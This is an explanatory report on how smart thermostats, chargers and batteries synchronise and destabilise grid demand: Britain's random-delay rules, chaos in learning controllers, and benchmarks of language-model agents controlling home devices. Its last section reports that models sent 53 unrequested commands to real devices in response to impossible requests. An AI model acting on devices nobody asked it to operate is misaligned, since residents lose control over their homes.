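A thermostat usually keeps a room within a temperature band by switching the equipment fully on or off. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, simulated 10,000 identical air conditioners set to 20 °C on a 28 °C day. Each one cools its room to 19.5 °C, switches off, and starts again when the room reaches 20.5 °C. With the parameters they chose, a unit runs for about 30 minutes, drawing 5.6 kW, and then stays off for about 75 minutes. As long as the units are at different points in this cycle, about 29% are running at any moment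 and their total power draw stays near 16 MW.

Suppose the grid operator wants to reduce the load a little and tells every thermostat to aim for 20.5 °C. The band moves to between 20 and 21 °C. The same parameters give this sequence:

1. Units that are running in rooms below 20 °C switch off at once. That is about half of the running units, so the load falls to around 8 MW.
2. Within 15 minutes, the other running units cool their rooms to 20 °C and switch off. No resting unit has reached 21 °C yet, so the load is zero.
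3. After about 40 minutes, the warmest rooms reach 21 °C and their units start.
4. After about an hour and 50 minutes, some 54% of the units are running. The load is 30 MW, almost twice its normal level.

Identical units would keep rising and falling together. When Bendtsen and Sridharan gave the rooms different thermal capacities, with a standard deviation of 10%, the swings faded slowly, and faster when the rooms differed more. The variety in a real town therefore offers some protection, but only after several cycles.

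Switching the equipment off briefly causes a similar rebound. Sinitsyn, Kundu and Backhaus (2012), in *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations*, simulated 10,000 slightly different air conditioners and forced them all off for ten minutes. The load fell from 60 MW to zero. When thermostat control resumed, the load jumped above 100 MW, a surge engineers call cold load pickup, and then oscillated. Many rooms had warmed past their upper limit while the units were off, so more units had to start than had been running before.

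These air conditioners have ordinary thermostats that do not learn. The operator's message alone is enough to synchronize them. An AI system that sent the same message to every house would produce the same swings unless its designers had accounted for them.

### Warm houses at six and cheap electricity

Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that Lee and Zhang's *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022) used data volunteered by owners of ecobee smart thermostats. It found that the average daily morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than in earlier estimates, which had left out thermostats automatically reheating homes after a lower overnight setting. If hundreds of homes start heating at 6 a.m., the grid's peak comes at 6:05, according to Industrial News. In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels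 are producing nothing.

The 40% figure comes from comparing these homes with earlier estimates, not with similar homes that have ordinary thermostats, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smart thermostats. Many households turned their heating down at night before smart thermostats went on sale. Zhang also told Utility Dive that the grid did not have this problem yet, because few homes had heat pumps in 2022. The concern was what would happen as more homes replaced their boilers.

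*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) models households with batteries that all see the same changing electricity price. Each controller charges the battery when the price is below a limit and otherwise runs the house from the battery. The limit falls as the battery fills, in one example from 40 cents per kWh when the battery is empty to 20 cents when it is full.

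This works well for the individual household. With a 40 kWh battery and the best limits, the average electricity cost fell by more than three quarters. But the households' purchases also synchronised, which produced extreme peaks in total demand. In the example, a household uses 0.5 kW on average and its 10 kWh battery charges at 2 kW. Ten thousand such households normally draw about 5 MW, but they draw about 25 MW when the price drops far enough for all of them to charge.

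Without batteries, the total electricity demand of many households stays close to a smooth daily pattern, and the deviations roughly follow a bell curve. Han and colleagues point out that once a common price drives purchases, large deviations become much more frequent than a bell curve implies. An engineer who sized a cable from the old statistics would underestimate the risk of overloading it.

The model probably overstates the alignment, because every household has the same battery and price limits, and prices don't rise when everybody buys. But customers of one supplier who own the same brand of battery could come fairly close to these conditions.

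Heating creates the same conflict between household savings and system costs. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) compares three simulated cases. When each household shifted its heating independently to save money, peak demand was 13% higher than when nobody shifted anything, and the total cost of generating electricity was 15% higher. When the households coordinated, the peak was 28% lower and the cost 14% lower. On a single street, scheduling by price can also cause a higher peak than no scheduling, according to the title of Hein and colleagues' study of the German feeder.

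### A trial with real heat pumps

In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, Müller and Jansen (2018) tested how well an operator can predict the behavior of a group of real devices. The test covered more than 300 occupied buildings on the Danish island of Bornholm. Their program could keep a heat pump off for a set time but could not make one start. When the time was up, the house's thermostat took over again.

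Before each experiment, Müller and Jansen predicted how much the load would fall and how high it would rebound. Both calculations start from the heat pump's duty cycle, the share of time it runs at a given outdoor temperature. If a pump runs 40% of the time, switching it off saves 40% of its rated power on average. They multiplied this saving by 0.88 because about 12% of the pumps failed to respond to a command.

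The rebound depends on how many houses need heat when the pumps may start again. If a house takes two hours to cool from the top of its temperature band to the bottom and its pump has been off for one hour, the pump has a 50% chance of starting immediately. It would have been running 40% of the time anyway, so under the formula, only the remaining 60% is extra load. The expected rebound is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of rated power.

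The table compares the predictions with what happened in 67 experiments.

| | Average load reduction | Peak of the rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| A quarter of the errors were below | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| A quarter of the errors were above | 12.3% | 40.5% |

In one typical experiment, 141 heat pumps stayed off from 10 to 11 p.m. The predicted reduction was 177.5 kW, and the actual reduction was 159.1 kW. The rebound that followed was predicted to reach 105.6 kW but reached 128.1 kW.

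The effect of switching the pumps off was easier to predict because they were at unrelated points in their cycles, so differences between houses largely cancelled out. By the end of the hour, the program had synchronized many of their cycles. Müller and Jansen say the errors were larger for the peak because it depends heavily on how closely the pumps' restarts coincide. A peak is also harder to predict than an hourly average because a timing difference of a few minutes changes the peak much more.

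Restarting the pumps at different times can reduce the rebound, even without better predictions of it. In two experiments with the same 74 buildings, the rebound peaked at 64.8 kW when all the pumps were free to start at noon, and stayed below 32.6 kW when the program released them one after another over 45 minutes. The program used each house's limit on how long its pump could stay off, so differences between the houses helped spread the restarts. This is only one pair of experiments, but the effect was large and the mechanism is simple.

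### Spreading the devices out

A staggered release requires a central program that knows something about each house. Bendtsen and Sridharan designed a method that needs no central program or messages between the air conditioners. When a new set point arrives, each unit narrows its temperature band by a random amount, so units that would have switched together switch at different times. The band then gradually returns to its normal width.

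A second, slower step spreads the units evenly. Each unit records when the units just before and after it switched, and next time it switches halfway between them. Suppose three units share a 105-minute cycle and switch at minutes 0, 4 and 50. The first stays at 0. The second moves to 25, halfway between 0 and 50, and the third moves to 54.5, halfway between 4 and the start of the next cycle. After another round they are at 0, 27.25 and 65, and they approach 0, 35 and 70. Bendtsen and Sridharan proved that any number of identical units following this rule converges to even spacing.

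In their simulations, the method removed most of the swings after about one cycle. The first peak after the broadcast was smaller but still large, and they conclude that a simple step in the set point is probably the wrong way to control such a group. The second step of the method also looks hard to carry out on a real grid. With 10,000 units spaced evenly over a 105-minute cycle, the units would be 0.63 seconds apart, so each would have to detect a change of 5.6 kW in a total of 16 MW more than once a second, which the random first step does not require.

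Sinitsyn and colleagues give each thermostat a small memory. An air conditioner that the operator switches off stores the room temperature at that moment. It then follows its normal cycle until it is off again at the stored temperature, and switches itself on. This returns every unit to its state before the command, so the units are as spread out across their cycles as before. The load swings once in the opposite direction but settles after about one cycle. Since the operator only broadcasts and the houses send nothing back, the method also avoids collecting data about when people are at home.

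Full coordination can lower the daily peak as well as prevent a spike. *COHORT* (2020) describes a system that schedules many different air conditioners together and cools houses in advance, when demand is low. Over 15 days, the system reduced the daily peak by an average of 12.5%, with air conditioning making up about a fifth of the total load. One of the homes was real and the others were simulated, so the result is better evidence for the scheduling method than for how thousands of real devices and connections would perform.

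### Britain's random delay

Britain has made one of the simplest remedies compulsory. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK government, 2021) require a home or workplace charger to wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its power. By default, the delay is up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second each time. The charger must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel a delay, and none applies when the charger is helping to balance the grid, because that requires a fast response.

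Without the delay, the load would jump from zero to 70 MW if all 10,000 chargers in the earlier example were set to start at midnight. If every delay up to 600 seconds is equally likely, about 17 chargers start each second and the load rises by 7 MW a minute. With the longer limit of 1,800 seconds, it rises by 2.3 MW a minute.

The random numbers also restore the independence between chargers that the common start time had removed. Five minutes after midnight, the expected load is 35 MW with a standard deviation of 0.35 MW, or 1%. The operator can't tell which chargers are running but can predict the rise in load closely, and power stations have ten minutes to increase their output to match it.

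The UK government reported in its December 2025 consultation, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, that some companies had read the owner's right to cancel a delay under the rule as permission to turn the function off permanently. New regulations would let owners cancel the delay only for one use at a time. They would also extend the delay to heat pumps, some other electric heaters and home batteries, where the government sees the same risk of "herding".

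The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would replace the 2021 regulations but keep the limits of 10 and 30 minutes. The requirements for heaters and batteries would apply from 31 December 2027. BEAMA, which represents equipment manufacturers, supports the programme but wants the random delays for car charging kept to a minimum.

When power returns to a district after a cut, every device that was running may restart in the same second, as in the simulation by Sinitsyn and colleagues. The consultation therefore proposes that devices wait for a random time before they resume. The delay would not apply when an owner switches a device on by hand, since people do that at different times. The proposal would begin as voluntary guidance, and the government intends to make it a legal requirement from 2029.

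### What a delay leaves unchanged

A random delay of up to ten minutes makes the load rise more slowly but doesn't lower its peak. A car that needs 9 kWh charges for about 80 minutes at 7 kW, so all 10,000 cars still charge together for more than an hour, and the load still reaches 70 MW. Spreading the start times randomly over six hours would keep the load to about 16 MW, but some cars might not be ready in the morning.

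On a single street, the delay makes little difference. The German feeder has spare capacity for about fourteen 11 kW chargers on a winter evening, and if twenty start within ten minutes of one another, the overload begins only a few minutes later than it would without the delay. Preventing the overload requires a limit on the group's total power.

Zhang makes the same distinction for heating. He told Utility Dive that exact synchronisation is easy to fix, and that the heat pumps in Cornell's graduate housing already start after random delays. The larger problem is that many cold houses need a lot of energy before sunrise, and for that he recommends better insulation.

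Controllers that share a forecast can also start acting together again after random delays have spread them out. Suppose 10,000 chargers start between 2:00 and 2:10 because electricity is cheap. At 2:30, a revised forecast shows that electricity will be cheaper at 4:00. All the controllers pause their chargers and restart them at 4:00. The random delay spreads each change over ten minutes, but the load still falls by 70 MW and later rises by 70 MW. More frequent forecasts would give the controllers more occasions to do this. Controllers that also learn from the results of their choices can cause further swings.

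The exemption for devices under direct outside control leaves another gap. Under the British draft, the delay does not apply when a company's signals directly control a device as part of a flexibility service, which changes when or how fast the device uses electricity. This makes sense when the company staggers its customers' devices itself, as Müller and Jansen did, because it can do so better than chance. But one mistaken command could then change the electricity use of thousands of devices in the same second. The government wants 12 GW of flexible household and business demand by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation*, equal to the combined demand of about 1.7 million 7 kW chargers.

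In August 2026, the UK government decided that these companies should need a licence from March 2028, with applications opening in March 2027, if Parliament agrees. It also proposed to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and neither trade electricity nor sell services to grid operators. An app that only moves its users' car charging to the cheapest hours might therefore need no licence, although it could synchronise their cars as effectively as any licensed company.

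## Devices that learn from one another's effects

Unlike a charger that follows a fixed price rule, a charger that learns may respond differently to the same prices next month, because each night's results change its rule. When many such chargers share a cable, each one's results also depend on what the others have learned. They can keep crowding into one time slot after another, even though each charger's rule steers it away from crowded slots.

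### Three ways learning undermines prediction

Concept drift is a change, after training, in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a heating model learned in January that the living room loses 10% of its temperature difference from outside every hour. In March the owners insulate the walls and the loss falls to 5%. When it is 0 °C outside, holding the room at 20 °C used to take 2 degrees of heating an hour and now takes 1. A controller that kept adding 2 degrees an hour without checking the thermometer would eventually bring the room to 40 °C. Feedback from the thermometer prevents that, but the model's forecasts of electricity use remain double the actual use until someone retrains it. An unusually cold night can also spoil a forecast because the model has too few examples of such nights, but that isn't concept drift if the house still loses heat as it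 did before.

A controller's own actions also affect which data it collects. Suppose a resident with flu once complained that the bedroom was too cold at 17 °C. The controller has kept it at 19 °C ever since and received no more complaints, so it collects no evidence that 17 °C is usually fine. An occasional trial at a lower temperature, which engineers call exploration, would supply that evidence but might annoy someone. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. If a model forecasts cheap electricity at two in the morning and enough batteries charge then in response, their demand raises the price.

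Other learning devices cause a third problem. Reinforcement learning for a single device usually assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same probability of each result. When several devices learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, which therefore changes as they learn. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this non-stationarity. Retraining can adapt a controller to new insulation because the house does not keep changing afterward. With several learners, retraining one controller changes the data that the others receive, and their retraining changes its data again.

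### Chargers choosing between two time slots

In a congestion game, an option becomes worse as more players choose it. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed a simple version in which drivers choose between two roads. The same mathematics can describe N car chargers that each choose between a two o'clock slot and a four o'clock slot.

Let x be the share of chargers that choose two o'clock; the rest choose four o'clock. Each charger raises what every car in its slot pays, by α cents at two o'clock and β cents at four o'clock. We choose the units so that α + β = 1.

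cost at two o'clock = α·N·x

cost at four o'clock = β·N·(1 − x)

The costs are equal when x = β, a share that Chotibut and colleagues call b. This split is a Nash equilibrium, so no charger could save money by switching on its own. In this game, it is also the cheapest split for the whole group.

Every charger chooses two o'clock with the same probability x, and with many chargers the share that choose it is very close to x. After each night, they all learn what both slots cost and apply a standard learning rule, the multiplicative weights update. The rule multiplies each slot's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that slot's cost in cents, where ε is the learning rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If ε is 0.01 and one slot cost 10 cents more than the other, the odds of choosing the more expensive slot fall by about 10%.

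The odds of choosing two o'clock are x/(1 − x). The difference in cost between the slots is α·N·x − β·N·(1 − x) = N(x − b), so each update multiplies the odds by

(1 − ε)^(N(x − b)) = exp(−a(x − b)), where a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε))

Solving for the next night's share gives

f(x) = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

The number a measures how strongly the group reacts. For small learning rates, a is roughly the learning rate times N. N is also the full range, in cents, over which the chargers can move the price difference.

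Now suppose the share is slightly above equilibrium, at b + d. The logarithm of the odds falls by a·d. Near equilibrium, a change of 1 in that logarithm changes the share by b(1 − b), so the next night's deviation is

(1 − a·b(1 − b))·d

The factor in front of d is the slope of f at equilibrium. Small deviations shrink if the slope is between −1 and 1, which requires

a < 2 / (b(1 − b))

For two equally expensive slots, b is 0.5 and the limit is 8. With a learning rate of 0.01, ln(1/0.99) is about 0.01005, so the limit is about 796 chargers.

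### On either side of the limit

The table shows the share of chargers at two o'clock in two groups that both start at 60%.

| Night | 597 chargers (a = 6) | 995 chargers (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 49.7% | 16.1% |
| Eventually | 50% every night | 85.5% and 14.5% on alternate nights |

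With 597 chargers the slope is −0.5, so each night's correction overshoots by about half the previous error. With 995 the slope is −1.5, so the errors grow until the group reaches a two-night cycle. Chotibut and colleagues proved that when b is 0.5, the share always settles at one half if a is 8 or less. If a is above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-night cycle.

The cycle is easy to forecast but expensive. Each night, one slot has 851 chargers instead of about 498, so at 7 kW each the peak load is 6.0 MW instead of 3.5 MW. The average car pays €3.74 a night instead of €2.49. As the group grows, nearly all the chargers use the same slot each night, and the average cost approaches twice the minimum.

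These costs rise in proportion to the load. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, studied costs that rise as a power p of the load. In symmetric networks, the average cost can then approach 2ᵖ times the minimum, or sixteen times for p = 4.

The cycle occurs because all the chargers respond to the previous night's prices at once. Better price data would not prevent it, because every charger already has the exact prices of both slots. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) illustrates this with two players who both choose the same option, see that the other is empty, and switch together. They will keep switching forever if they always pick whichever option was cheaper last time. If only one player may move at a time, the first move puts them on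 different options and the switching stops.

### Unequal slots and chaos

Suppose the four o'clock slot has less spare capacity, so that each charger adds 0.7 cents there but 0.3 cents at two o'clock. At equilibrium, 70% of the chargers choose two o'clock. The limit on a rises to 9.52, or about 948 chargers. As the group grows beyond that limit, the share choosing two o'clock alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually, for some group sizes, never settles into a repeating pattern. Chotibut and colleagues proved that whenever b is not 0.5, a large enough demand makes the system chaotic.

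With about 1,490 chargers (a = 15), a difference of one or two chargers on the first night is enough to spoil a forecast a few weeks later:

| Night | Start at 60.0% | Start at 60.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 7 | 32% | 32% |
| 11 | 42% | 44% |
| 15 | 40% | 51% |
| 17 | 45% | 31% |
| 19 | 37% | 66% |

Over these nights, small errors grow by a little over a third per night on average, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.3.

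The proof uses Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition of chaos. This definition requires an uncountable set of starting points where the gap between the paths from any two points repeatedly shrinks almost to nothing and then widens. Li and Yorke showed that for a continuous rule with one variable, like this one, a single three-step cycle guarantees such a set.

A system can be chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition without most starting points leading to irregular behaviour. With about 1,990 chargers (a = 20) and a start at 60%, the system is chaotic in this sense, but the share settles into a regular three-night cycle of about 99.99%, 97% and 13%. An operator therefore can't judge from a proof of chaos how hard the load will be to forecast, which depends on the size of the group and where it starts.

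### What stays predictable

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average of the nightly share is exactly b, even when the share is chaotic. Each night the logarithm of the odds changes by −a(x − b). The share eventually stays within a range that excludes 0 and 1, so the logarithm stays bounded. Its average change per night must therefore approach zero, which means that x averages b. In the example with 1,490 chargers, the averages over the first 18 nights are already 70.4% and 69.9%.

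For these 1,490 chargers, the share at two o'clock eventually stays between about 30% and 99.9%, with an average of 70%. The two o'clock slot therefore needs capacity for nearly all of them. An engineer who checked only monthly averages would miss this range and conclude that the group had found its equilibrium.

Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, give another reason not to rely on averages. They added a rare disruption to one of the two options, such as an accident on a road, and a shared estimate of its risk that all players update from experience. Even when the equilibrium is stable, the group may instead fall into regular cycles or chaos. Small differences in the group's starting split between the options or in its initial risk estimate can change which of these it reaches, but the long-run averages are the same in every case.

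For chargers, the rare disruption might be a power cut in one of the slots. A group that had settled could start swinging after a single cut, without any change to its software. In the basic game with two equal slots, a group below the limit always returns to equilibrium.

### Changing the learning rule

The simplest way to restore convergence is to make the chargers learn more slowly. For 10,000 chargers and two equal slots, the learning rate must be below about 0.0008, so a price difference of 10 cents would change the odds by less than 1%. Piliouras and colleagues show that other standard learning rules, including a form of gradient descent, also become chaotic in large groups. The usual guarantees of convergence require dividing the learning rate by the worst possible congestion, but they point out that this makes each player respond very little to the delays it actually experiences.

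Palaiopanos and colleagues found a rule with a much broader guarantee. It multiplies each probability by (1 − ε × cost) instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. They proved that it converges in every congestion game, with any number of players and even with different learning rates, provided that each player's learning rate times the largest possible cost stays below 1. With 995 chargers, a full slot costs about 497 cents, so the learning rate must be below about 0.002, a fifth of the rate in the earlier example. At that rate, the original rule would also converge in the two-slot game.

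A learning rate can also shrink over time. If it starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nights, 10,000 chargers come within the limit after about five months. But Chotibut and colleagues show that the group can stay chaotic forever if its size grows as fast as the learning rate shrinks. Slow learning also makes the chargers slow to adapt to concept drift. After a few years, they would hardly respond if a new tariff made four o'clock much cheaper.

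*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that large groups can still become chaotic when players adapt their learning rates. The players learn faster when the two options have performed about equally on average and slower when one has been clearly better, but their learning rate never falls below a fixed minimum. The chaos arises partly because the two options perform about equally on average in a group that swings back and forth, so the rule raises the learning rate when it should lower it.

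Forgetting has mixed effects. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022), players move the logarithm of their odds part of the way back towards zero before they respond to the latest costs. If σ is the fraction they forget each time, the limit for two equal slots is

a < 4(2 − σ)

Without forgetting, the limit is 8. If the chargers forget half each night, the limit falls to 6, or about 597 chargers, so instability first appears with fewer chargers.

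Bielawski and colleagues proved, however, that in very large groups forgetting replaces chaos with a two-step cycle when b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). For the slots with a 70% equilibrium, this would require the chargers to forget more than about 57% each night. The load would then be easy to forecast, though still far from the cheapest split. Forgetting also moves the resting point towards an even split, so the two slots would no longer cost the same even if the group settled.

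Having chargers update at different times addresses the cause more directly. If each charger updates its odds on a random tenth of nights, the group makes only a tenth of the correction each night. Near equilibrium, this raises the limit tenfold, to about 7,960 chargers for two equal slots. The random delays that Britain requires would not do this, because they change when a charger starts within a slot, not how often it learns.

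### Many players and many options

A charger that can use any quarter-hour of the night has far more than two options. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated pairs of players with 50 options each. They drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned. The players' choices settled down, repeated in cycles or became chaotic, depending on how quickly the players forgot and how directly their interests conflicted.

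Some of this chaos could still be forecast for a while by finding similar moments in the past and seeing what had happened next. In other games, so many quantities varied independently that forecasting this way would have taken an unreasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method would settle down in such games.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players. Each player keeps a score for every option. At each step, the player reduces all the scores by a fraction α, which is the rate of forgetting, and adds what each option would have paid. A second number, β, determines how strongly the player favours options with high scores. When the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another and there are very many options, learning settles at a unique resting point only if

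α/β > √(e·(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The required ratio is about 1.6 for two players, 5 for ten and 12.7 for sixty. Players in larger groups therefore have to forget faster or respond less strongly to their scores. For competing players, the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows, and most of what replaces it is chaos. Players with shared interests may still settle down, but in one of several places depending on where they start.

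The formula comes from a calculation that assumes an unlimited number of options. Sanders and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten options each would need a hundred billion payoffs. With two players and 50 options, the results matched the theory well. With five players and four options, learning settled more often than the theory predicted. The simulations did not cover large groups, so the claim about them relies on the calculation.

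Forgetting helps in these random games but lowers the first limit in the two-slot game, because the instabilities have different causes. The chargers overshoot because they make large corrections once a night. A congestion game like theirs would converge if they learned continuously in tiny steps. The random games can be chaotic even though Sanders and colleagues assume that the players learn in tiny steps. Slower learning alone would therefore stabilize the two-slot game but might not stabilize a game with more complicated conflicts.

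### From the models to real devices

Real payoffs are more regular than the random ones Sanders and colleagues assume. In their games, a small change in one player's action can completely change another's payoff. On a street, moving one car's charging from 2:00 to 2:15 slightly reduces the load at 2:00 and slightly increases it at 2:15, and other costs hardly change. The congestion game captures this regularity, so it is probably the better guide for chargers. Random games may be more relevant where many kinds of equipment with different owners interact, but the √(e·(p − 1)) formula does not give a limit on the number of devices in a house.

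The number of chargers matters in the two-slot game only because each one changes the price. Ten thousand chargers spread across a national grid may hardly affect it, in which case *a* stays small however many there are. On the German feeder, the households' prices don't depend on the street's load, so this learning loop can't arise through them. It could arise if the grid operator introduced a local price that rose with the load, or if chargers slowed down when the transformer was full and learned to avoid those hours. A price meant to spread demand could cause the swings if it changes too much from night to night.

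The basic model also assumes that every charger has the same learning rate, learns the cost of both slots and updates every night. Differences between households should help when they spread the updates over time, but different learning rates alone do not reliably prevent complex behaviour. Metaxas and Sapsis cite 2025 research in which such behaviour persisted in groups with unequal learning rates.

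Differences in learning speed can also cause problems even when the system is stable. In *Inequality in congestion games with learning agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated commuters on a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. New lines could reduce total travel costs but widen the gap between groups, because fast learners took the best new routes before others had adapted. Households with better charging software might gain a similar advantage over their neighbours.

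The closest of these studies to an IoT system is a simulation by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, which Chotibut and colleagues describe. Twenty mobile devices learned to choose among three wireless networks, using the multiplicative weights update and a related method for devices that get feedback only on the option they choose. Their choices did not settle, and they performed worse than devices using a simple greedy rule. Appavoo and colleagues attributed this to slow convergence, so the result isn't evidence of chaos, but it shows that learning can perform badly in a group far smaller than the theorems cover.

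None of these results comes from learning controllers installed in buildings, traffic systems or power grids. The Bornholm trial used real heat pumps, but its program did not learn from the results. The proofs show that learning can destabilise a group of devices under stated conditions, but not how often real systems meet those conditions.

A grid operator without access to the chargers' software could still look in ordinary load records for the first signs that chargers are overcorrecting from night to night. In the two-slot game with 597 chargers, 20 extra cars at two o'clock tonight lead to a shortfall of about 10 tomorrow. The shortfall grows as more households join, and at the limit it is as large as tonight's excess. If real loads showed this alternating pattern after allowing for the weather and the day of the week, the operator could reduce the price response or stagger the updates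 before the swings began to grow. If an excess one night were usually followed by another the next, overcorrection would be an unlikely explanation for any swings.

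## Language-model agents in charge of devices

A language-model agent can choose any device in the house and any setting based on whatever a resident says, whereas a learning charger chooses only among a few time slots. Agents now handle direct commands well. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested nine models on data from two real buildings. The best model handled 115 of 116 device requests exactly right, either sending the correct commands or correctly doing nothing. Agents are less dependable when a request involves timing, and groups of agents often do worse than a single one.

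### From a sentence to a lamp

Kasnesis and colleagues studied Wactorz, an open-source program that adds language-model agents to Home Assistant, a platform on which people run their own smart homes. When a resident asks it to dim the living-room lamp to 50%, the request passes through four steps:

1. A language model sorts the request into one of four groups: immediate device control, management of devices and automations, lasting rules, or anything else.
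2. The program assembles a prompt from the request, some instructions and a list of every device in the home. This prompt averages about 28,000 tokens (fragments of words).
3. A language model returns a command with fixed fields: the type of device (light), the action (turn on), the lamp's identifier and the brightness (50%).
4. Home Assistant passes the command to the lamp, which dims.

A lasting rule, such as "turn on the hall light when the front door opens", takes more work. One model call plans the automation, and another writes a small Python program for anything the standard forms don't cover, which then runs in the home by itself. A mistake in the program can stay hidden until someone opens the door, which may be days after the request.

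### Where the outcome can change

The same request can lead to different commands on different days. One cause is that a language model usually samples its next token at random from the probabilities it calculates. Turning the randomness down does not remove all variation, as the reliability tests described earlier showed. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, that the steps an agent takes also depend on which tools are available at the time. An agent that can't reach the thermostat might turn on a plug-in heater instead.

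Ordinary wording can also be ambiguous. The correct response to "Turn off the air conditioner in my room" depends on which family member says it, and "it's stuffy in here" has several acceptable responses.

The agent's information also goes out of date. An example prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists each device's settings at the moment of the request, such as a bedroom light's brightness of 65. Suppose a resident wants the kitchen lights off when the dishwasher finishes. The agent reads that the dishwasher has 40 minutes left and schedules the lights to turn off in 40 minutes. If someone then pauses the dishwasher, the lights will go off before it finishes.

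Finally, the supplier of a cloud-hosted model can replace it while nothing in the house changes. A larger model does not always handle device requests better. Kasnesis and colleagues found that a model with four billion parameters got 51% of requests right, while a smaller model from the same family got 62%. They released their tests as a script that owners can rerun after a change.

A model stored in the house changes only when someone replaces it. In a live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues used local models for routing and device commands, and a cloud model only to plan automations and write code. This arrangement succeeded on 39 of 43 requests, the same as using the cloud model for everything, at 28% of the cost. These counts exclude three cases that failed for reasons outside the models. The models that directly control devices can therefore stay the same until the owner chooses to update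 them.

### Tests in simulated homes

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would refuse impossible instructions. It used more than 170,000 generated instructions for 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some instructions named devices or functions that the home lacked, and the model was supposed to respond to those with an error message. GPT-4o failed all 97 test instructions that combined several impossible operations, although it recognised many of the individual operations as impossible. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its success rate to 62%.

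Long instructions were hard for every model in 2025. Instructions that mixed possible and impossible operations contained about six operations on average, and a model had to get all of them right to succeed. The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.86 on individual operations but completed only 38% of the instructions. Most of the difference is due to the number of operations, since an agent that gets each operation right 86% of the time gets six in a row right about 40% of the time.

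HomeBench checks commands against a list of correct answers and does not model what happens in the room afterwards. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *SimuHome*, a simulator that updates temperature, humidity, light and air quality ten times per simulated second and can skip ahead to check whether a scheduled action worked. They tested 18 models on 600 tasks, half of them impossible. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests 13 models on 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. The table shows a leading model's success rates in each study on comparable kinds of request, excluding SimuHome's impossible tasks.

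| Request | GPT-5.1 in SimuHome | Gemini 3.1 Pro in SMH-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 100% | 88% |
| Clear command | 86% | 94% |
| Vague complaint or goal | 80% | 92% |
| Scheduled or triggered action | 56–72% | 64% |

The two studies used different tasks, so the columns do not measure progress from one model to the next. Scheduling was the weakest category in both. No model in SMH-Bench exceeded 71% on scheduling, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% across all categories.

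Seo and colleagues trace part of the problem to missing feedback. An agent that sends an invalid command to a device gets an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successful runs with clear commands included such a recovery. But a scheduler only confirms that it has stored the plan. GPT-4.1 repaired at most 18.5% of the failures in any scheduling category when the researchers asked it to review its own schedules, but 55% to 67% when the system immediately reported that the scheduled commands had failed.

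Seo and colleagues suggest that agents first try their plans in a fast simulation, because failures in a real home can be detected only after they happen. Sevinç and colleagues include a simulation for this purpose in their reference design. A simulation would catch only mistakes whose effects it models correctly, and the apartment measurements described earlier suggest that modelling them correctly is difficult.

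*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that can be understood only by seeing the room or hearing its sounds, such as "turn that off" from someone pointing at a fan. The best of 16 models, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved 73% of the goals, compared with 82% for people. The model nearly matched people when the speaker named the device (81% against 82%), but fell well behind when the speaker said something like "my room" (57% against 80%).

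Some of the errors have a simple geometric cause. If a speaker facing the camera mentions the light "on my right", that light is on the left of the picture. Three of the four models that Jung and colleagues examined closely got more than 70% of such cases wrong.

Suppliers have released stronger models since these tests, so the results are a better guide to which requests are difficult than to how often a current agent would fail.

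### Real homes and wrong devices

Kasnesis and colleagues used a household and an office with different equipment, and many of their impossible requests named something that only the other building had. The nine models together sent 70 commands in response to impossible requests. Of these, 53 named a real device in the building and were valid commands that nobody had asked for.

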